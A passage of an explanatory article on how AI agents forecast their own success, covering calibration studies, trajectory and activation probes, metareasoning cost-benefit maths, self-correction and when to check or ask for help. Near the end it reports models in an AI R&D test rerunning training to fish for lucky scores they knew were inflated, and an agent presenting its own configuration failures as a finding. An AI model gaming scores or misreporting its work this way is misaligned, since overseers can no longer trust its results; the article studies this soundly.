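Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it doubted that anyone could identify the exact name of a browser setting without outside documentation. It gave 82% after seeing a tidy piece of code that supplied a name, but the code failed.

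Selection could produce the same effect even if the review is unbiased. An agent usually submits its work when it can find nothing more to fix, so the remaining errors are mostly ones its own checks missed. A reviewer based on the same model is likely to miss many of them too. Favouritism towards a model's own work is a weaker explanation. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

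Searching for bugs gave the best calibration of the three. In one example, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix that added a missing field an 85% chance of success. The bug search found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and lowered the forecast to 25%. But for GPT, the bug search lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures, so a simple statistical correction to the ordinary reviews worked better. Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more on failures, though again the difference was not significant.

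Even with the bug search, the forecasts were far from reliable. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always forecasting each model's average success rate would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

The much better final forecasts in Li and colleagues' study show that seeing finished work does not always mislead an agent. An agent that has searched for a fact may know that it never found a page matching every clue, but a faulty program can look complete, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run the code. In the command-line tasks, where agents saw the results of their commands, final forecasts had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87.

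Newer models seem to judge the average quality of their finished work better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found noticeably better calibration in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where it became worse in some of the newest models. The customer-service results cover only 26 of the original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Those errors, like the grading mistakes described earlier, had made the agents look more overconfident than they were.

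### Reading the run instead of asking

A separate program can estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities and structure of a completed run, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and how many steps the agent took. A logistic regression, fitted to graded runs, turns these features into a probability of success:

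confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

Each x is a feature, each w is its fitted weight, and b is a constant. The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful features with the agent's stated confidence.

| | Factual questions | Graduate-level science | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, trajectory method | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
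| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, trajectory method | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The method clearly improved discrimination on the first two sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, calibration error almost disappeared but discrimination barely changed. A calibrator that had mainly learned how rarely the agent succeeds would produce this pattern.

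A transfer test supports that reading. Zhang and colleagues fitted the calibrator to an easier multiple-choice test and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked runs as well as when they fitted it to the exam itself, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a calibration error of 0.504. To get accurate probabilities, a developer would therefore need some graded runs of the new kind of task or a broad enough mixture of training tasks. A calibrator fitted to seven varied question sets had a calibration error of 0.118 on unfamiliar assistant tasks, compared with 0.142 for one fitted directly to those tasks, though the latter was better at separating successful runs from failed ones.

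A model's activations may hold more information about whether it will succeed than its token probabilities do. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests a probe that reads the activations at the end of each action, before the agent submits its work. The probe averages them over the run, compresses them to 64 numbers and predicts success with a logistic regression. Across three small open models, each doing three kinds of programming task, its AUROC averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration and 0.55 for calibrated token probabilities. The probe beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

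Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agents for their confidence, so their results do not show how much better the probe is than self-report. The runs were also short, with at most ten turns. Since each model made only one run per task, the probe might have detected only which tasks were difficult, not how a particular attempt was going.

### Training forecasts on the final outcome

The calibration rewards described earlier score a model's confidence in one answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the same idea to whole tasks. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B stated its confidence with every action in ALFWorld, a simulated household explored through text. Part of the reward for each step was a Brier penalty that compared this confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt.

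Over all steps, training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.05–0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones. The untrained agent's confidence averaged 47.5%, and training lowered this to 8–16%. Always stating 5.7% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored 0.044–0.054.

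Discrimination is also easy to overstate because failed attempts are longer, so late steps come mostly from failures. In the untrained agent's runs, ranking early steps above late ones gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence. Hathidara therefore focused on the first three steps, where step number does not help predict success. On these steps, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

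### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara ran the agent several times on each task and calculated two further AUROCs to find out what the agent had learned. The between-task score uses the agent's average confidence on each task, so it measures whether the agent recognises tasks it tends to succeed at. The within-task score compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.

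Over the first three steps, the between-task score rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one version's gain was statistically significant. The agent also recognised hard tasks earlier. In a test that always took its most likely output, the untrained agent stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first-step confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

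The within-task score was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, Hathidara reports a significant early gain within tasks, but the score over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is about chance. An agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.52.

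The training method probably explains this. The agent made six attempts at each task in a batch. When all six failed, the reward lowered its confidence on that task as a whole. The agent could learn how a failing attempt differs from a successful one only from tasks with mixed results, and an agent that succeeds 20% of the time produces few of those.

An agent's forecasts of success can be perfectly calibrated without helping it decide whether to change course during an attempt. Suppose an agent solves task A in 80% of attempts and task B in 20%, and states the matching percentage throughout every attempt. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of attempts at each task, have an AUROC of 0.80. They would help the agent choose A or ask someone else to do B. But because they never change during an attempt, the agent can't use them to detect that a particular attempt at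 A has gone wrong. To decide whether to start again, it has to compare its current attempt's chance of success with that of a fresh attempt, and these forecasts are the same for both.

Some evidence suggests that late in a run, agents can judge how well their particular attempt is going, not just how hard the task is. When Li and colleagues compared research tasks of similar difficulty, confidence was more closely related to correctness after the agent's last change of direction than before it. But by then the agent has often done most of the work.

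## Deciding when to check, change course or ask for help

An agent with a reasonably accurate estimate of its chance of success still has to decide how to act on it. Checking its work might catch an error but takes time and money, as do searching, asking a colleague and running a stronger model. Researchers call the study of these choices metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. Its main ideas are decades older than language models.

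### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality in *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971). Type I rationality means choosing the action with the highest expected value, as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II rationality also takes that time and effort into account. A chess player with a minute left on the clock can be Type II rational even if they play a move they would reject after an hour's analysis.

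In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz proposed designing programs to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the harm of delay. In medicine, for example, a quick diagnosis may be worth more than a better one if the patient gets worse during the wait. He favoured methods that give a usable rough answer early and improve it gradually, so that a program can stop when further improvement no longer justifies the delay.

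Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general formula in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In simplified form, the value of a computation c is:

value of c = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

E is the expected value over the possible results of c, given the agent's current beliefs. If no result could change the agent's choice, the first two terms are equal and the computation has negative value. The formula also applies to searching or asking a person, though these bring in new evidence, while a computation only works out what the agent's existing information implies.

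Calculating this value exactly is usually harder than solving the original problem, because the agent would have to consider every result the computation might have, every further computation it might then do, and so on. The calculation also takes time, so the agent would need to work out whether it was worth doing.

Russell and Wefald avoided this regress with two approximations. The agent considers only single steps of computation, and it values each one as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. It uses statistics on similar past steps to estimate how much a step is likely to change its opinion. They used this approach to choose which positions a program should examine in the board game Othello, and the program beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

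An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop checking too soon. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Acting on it gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while abstaining scores 0. A weak check uses up 0.1 points and gives a warning for 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. After one warning, the answer still has a 54% chance of being right, so the agent would act anyway and the check seems worthless. A second, independent warning would lower the chance to 37%, and the agent would abstain. Checking once, and again only after a warning, scores about 0.31 points more on average than acting at once, but an agent that looks one step ahead would not make the first check.

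### When a check pays for itself

Now suppose the agent has a better check, which costs 1, catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. The payoffs are the same, and the agent abstains if the check finds an error. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, acting at once is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

Checking first is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5.4

An agent that wrongly believes its chance of success is 95% calculates an expected value of 9 for acting at once and 8.4 for checking first, so it skips the check. It then averages only 4, which is 1.4 less than if it had checked. The agent compared the two options correctly but overestimated its own reliability.

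If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and checking first is worth 12p − 3. Checking is the best choice when p is between 25% and 87.5%. The agent should abstain without checking below that range and act at once above it.

| Chance of being right | Abstain | Act at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −6 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 0 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 9 | 8.4 |

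Overconfidence does harm here only when it moves the estimate across one of these boundaries. GPT-5.2 Codex forecast 70% success in Kaddour and colleagues' tests and achieved 35%, and with these payoffs it should check at either figure. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and achieved 22%, so it would act at once when it should abstain.

The quality of the check matters as much. With a 70% chance of being right, a check that catches a share r of errors and raises false alarms on a share f of right answers improves on acting at once by:

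3r − 7f − 1

Even with no false alarms, the check has to catch more than a third of errors to be worth running. If it catches 80% of them, a false alarm rate of 20% cancels the whole gain, because the agent throws away a fifth of its right answers, which outnumber the wrong ones. A model that checks its own work can have both a low catch rate and a high false alarm rate, because it tends to miss the errors it makes every time and may abandon right answers.

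### Whether models act on what they know

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is the largest test of whether self-knowledge guides action, covering 16 models from eight developers. In the first stage, the models answered 5,000 questions on eight subjects. Wang counted a subject as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. In a later stage, the models worked on 597 agent tasks, each with two parts that needed skills from different subjects. For each part, they could do the work themselves, use a tool or defer to someone else.

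The main measure is the share of parts in weak subjects that a model did by itself and got wrong. Wang measured it under four conditions:

| What the model received | Unaided failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 60.0% |
| Its own scores from the first stage | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that used the scores to decide what to hand over | 14.3% |

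The second row is the best evidence that models fail to use information about themselves. The prompt told these models about their weakness, so they didn't have to detect it themselves, but they still behaved as before. The instruction helped somewhat, but it may only have made them more cautious about everything. The measure doesn't penalize unnecessary handovers, so a model that handed over every task would get a perfect 0%.

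The result for outside control is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason. A program that hands over work in weak subjects will reduce failures in those subjects almost by definition. Wang also compares this program with others that hand over the same amount of work based on the model's confidence in each answer. Those programs had failure rates of 30% to 32%, compared with 0% for handing over by subject. But the measure doesn't count errors caught in strong subjects, which the confidence-based methods can catch.

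The outside program helped, but by much less than the fall from 60.0% to 14.3% suggests. The whole system's success rate is a fairer measure. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper who was right on 50.2% of the parts it received, and would have risen by 25.1 percentage points with a helper who was right 80% of the time. The model would have failed 61.3% of the tasks that the program handed over, and the other handovers were unnecessary.

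MIRROR also shows why self-knowledge about single subjects may not be enough to guide an agent. On 112 tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none was right more than 54% of the time. In another experiment, models received feedback in one subject and then bet on further questions. Most bet about the same in that subject as in an unrelated one, unlike the models that learned to turn down programming contracts after failing at them.

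Some of the paper's other evidence is weak. Wang calls all 16 models overconfident because each has a positive "MIRROR gap", but this is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it answers normally and when it bets on its answers, so it cannot be negative and includes no measure of confidence. Twenty human volunteers had no unaided failures, but they had already answered nearly everything correctly in the first stage, so they had few weaknesses to manage. The test included only one leading commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 93.7% of weak parts when given only the task, and newer models may behave differently.

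### Dividing effort between problems

An agent with several problems and a fixed budget has to decide which of them deserve more work. Suppose it can make six attempts at three programming problems, with tests that show when an attempt succeeds. Its chance of success on each attempt is 90% for the first problem, 30% for the second and 1% for the third. If attempts are independent and s is the chance of success on each, the nth attempt at a problem adds:

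s × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹

Two attempts at each problem would solve 1.52 problems on average. The best plan makes two attempts at the easy problem, four at the medium one and none at the hardest, and solves 1.75 on average. An agent that gave most of its effort to the problem that seemed hardest would waste it. The agent needs to know where more work is likely to change the result, which may not be where it is likely to fail.

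Outside programs can exploit this. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, chose how to use computation on mathematics problems according to their difficulty. With about a quarter of the computation, this could match the usual method of sampling many answers and picking the best. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers per question and left that computation out of the comparison. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) describes a less computationally demanding approach, in which a small predictor estimates how much each question would gain from more computation. It cut computation by up to half with no loss of quality.

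Cao and colleagues' experiment showed that models divide effort less well by themselves, but training can change this. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) based a training reward on Russell and Wefald's formula. The reward rose when written reasoning made the right answer more probable and fell as the reasoning got longer. Three models trained this way produced 20% to 37% fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step methods, at about the same accuracy. They saved tokens by learning to reason briefly when reasoning would add little.

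### Correcting an answer without new evidence

Early work on self-correction reported that models improved when they reviewed their own answers. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that many of these gains depended on the answer key, which earlier researchers had used to decide when the model should stop revising and which a working agent would not have. The table shows their results for GPT-4 on samples of at most 200 questions.

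| | First answer | After reviewing its answer | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Questions combining several facts | 49.0% | 49.0% | 59.0% |

The older GPT-3.5 did far worse on the common-sense questions, where reviewing its own answers lowered its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that the answer has problems. Even the gains with the answer key overstate self-correction, because a model that learns after each attempt whether it was wrong can answer a five-option question by elimination.

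Whether a revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If p is the chance that the first answer is right, a revision changes accuracy by:

(1 − p) × repair rate − p × spoil rate

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash try competition mathematics problems a second time. The model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because it corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revising would improve expected accuracy only for answers with less than about a 24% chance of being right.

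Training with reinforcement learning over both attempts turned the loss into a gain, from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The repair rate rose only to about 15%, but the spoil rate fell to about 2%, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. At these rates, revising any answer with less than about an 86% chance of being right would raise expected accuracy, so the model no longer needed to judge very well which answers to revise.

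Models correct their mistakes more reliably when they have feedback from outside. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and found that self-correction worked well when the model had accurate external feedback, such as the result of running code. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

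Later work suggests that models often fail to correct errors in their own text even though they are able to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. That word gives no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to find it and needed only a prompt to look for it.

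Modern reasoning models have learned to write such prompts to themselves, but this does not guarantee that their reviews are sound. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites evidence that reasoning models can reinforce an error by reflecting on it and still state the result with high confidence.

### Stopping too late and switching too soon

Reasoning models often continue long after they have found an answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen and colleagues reported that QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, worked through 13 solutions when asked to add two and three. Repeated solutions mostly agreed with the first and added little accuracy. *First Try Matters* (2025) found the same pattern in eight later models on five sets of mathematics problems. Once a model had written a candidate answer, its further reasoning rarely changed it.

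By Russell and Wefald's formula, most of this extra work has almost no value because it is very unlikely to change the answer. But an agent that cut all of it would lose some real corrections. The early-stopping method in *First Try Matters* used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with how much the tokens cost.

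A better stopping rule would end the reasoning once the current answer is probably right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether each intermediate answer was correct. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high enough saved 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Without the probe, the model kept reasoning even when its activations already indicated that its answer was probably correct.

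*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", a program makes it give a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the answer's token probabilities are high enough. Across 11 models, this shortened the reasoning by 19% to 80% on average and slightly raised accuracy. But even unsound reasoning makes the model assign a high probability to the resulting answer, so this kind of rule can stop a model just after it reaches a wrong answer.

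Models can also abandon a good approach too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that when reasoning models answered hard mathematics problems incorrectly, more than 70% of the responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. The researchers raised accuracy by penalizing words that introduce a new approach, which kept the model on each one for longer. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an approach is promising, so its success suggests that the models were switching too readily.

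### Searching, asking and handing over

An agent that doubts its answer can look for outside help instead of thinking longer. Searching usually takes the least effort, but it carries risk because models readily adopt false claims from documents. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that retrieved text helped most with little-known subjects and could mislead models on well-known ones. They used a subject's popularity as an outside estimate of how well the model knew it, and searched only when popularity was below a threshold. This improved accuracy and used fewer resources than searching every time.

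Asking a person for help takes their attention, so an agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does. Ren and colleagues (2023) built a rule for this in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model lists possible next actions for a robot and gives each a probability. If someone asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, putting either bowl in may be plausible.

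The developers set the threshold for asking by using past tasks with known answers. Suppose they have 99 such tasks and will accept a 10% failure rate. They rank the tasks by the probability that the model gave to the right action and use the tenth lowest as the threshold. On a new task, the robot keeps every action with at least that probability. If only one action is left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks for help. The kept actions will include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided that new tasks resemble the old ones. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the robot will then ask more often.

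Software agents face a similar choice when their instructions are incomplete. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) removed details from bug reports and let agents question a simulated user. Answers to good questions improved the agents' results considerably, but the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they could not reliably decide when to ask.

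Handing a question to a stronger model can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. *FrugalGPT* (2023) describes a cascade in which a cheap model answers first, a small scoring program estimates whether the answer is acceptable, and a more expensive model takes over if it is not. On some tasks, the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98% lower cost.

Handing a task to a stronger model can now be slow and expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports figures from Artificial Analysis showing that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks. Suppose a cheaper model costs $1 per task and hands 30% of its tasks to Fable. The average cost per task is then 1 + 0.3 × 26.54, or about $9. If Fable is 30 percentage points more likely to succeed on the tasks it receives, each handover is worth the money only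 if a success is worth at least 26.54/0.3, or about $88, more than a failure. The wait may matter more than the money to someone who needs an answer in a conversation.

The value of asking for help depends on the helper's accuracy on the tasks it receives, which are harder than average if the agent chooses well. In MIRROR, the helper was right only about half the time on these tasks. A stronger model trained on similar data may share some of the agent's errors. A person who receives too many unnecessary questions may start approving answers without reading them. In the Delegate Game, only one model delegated well enough for its team to outscore the team's better member.

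### Failures of judgment in research work

Short questions barely test these decisions, because a wrong choice spoils only one answer, whereas an early error in a research project can waste all the work that follows. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

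A follow-up in November 2026 included two newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

These two habits can reinforce each other. A model that thinks its first attempt is better than a skilled person's will see little value in revising it, however carefully it weighs costs and benefits. It will also gain little from asking for help, because it may reject the better version. The finding that models readily drop their own factual answers when a document contradicts them concerns a different situation. A document supplies a plain claim the model can adopt, while comparing two pieces of research requires the model to recognise what makes one better.

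Some failures occur because nothing alerts the agent to a problem. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A better rule for weighing doubts would not have helped, because the agent seems to have had none. A simple outside test could alert the agent in such cases, such as a program that stops the experiment for inspection whenever more than 5% of runs return nothing.

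In other cases, the agent recognises a problem with its approach and continues anyway. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training models. When they got stuck, both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. The best of five equally good runs will score, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

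Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. If the models were trying to get a high score by any means, their monitoring and control both worked, but they used what they knew to pursue the wrong goal. Better self-knowledge would not fix that problem. They would also differ from the models in MIRROR, which ignored their own scores with nothing obvious to gain.

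Changing course can also make things worse. Epoch's test compared the agents' inventions with a technique from a recent paper, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably been trained on the paper, started to build this technique but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. GPT-6 Astra kept a partial version and got the highest score of any model, though still below the paper's.

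Whether an agent should give up on an idea after failed experiments depends partly on how confident it was at the start. Suppose a sound idea fails in half of early experiments, because of bugs or poor settings, and an unsound one fails in 90%. An agent that starts out 80% confident in an idea should be 41% confident after three independent failures, and might sensibly try something else. If it remembers that the idea worked in a published paper and starts out 95% confident, it should still be 77% confident after those failures. Its own implementation is then the more likely cause, and looking for a bug is probably more useful than trying a new idea. If all three failures came from the same bug, they provide little more evidence against the idea than one failure would, so the agent has even less reason to give up.

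Researchers need different tests to distinguish these failures. They can check whether an agent has any signal of trouble by asking it to judge the finished work separately or by reading its activations with a probe. They can check whether it uses the signal by putting the warning directly into the prompt, as Wang did in MIRROR, and seeing whether its actions change. Upreti and colleagues propose inserting different kinds of errors into tool results. An agent that corrects a typing mistake but switches tools when a tool cannot do the job is responding to the cause of the error, unlike one that repeats the same call every time.

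A change in strategy counts as success in such a test only if the agent would have performed worse by carrying on as before, according to Fleig-Goldstein's definition, which Liu and colleagues quote in their survey. To measure this, researchers can save an agent's state at the moment it changes course and run it many times from there, making it continue in half of the runs and switch in the other half. If the runs that continue succeed more often, the agent would have done better to keep its original plan.
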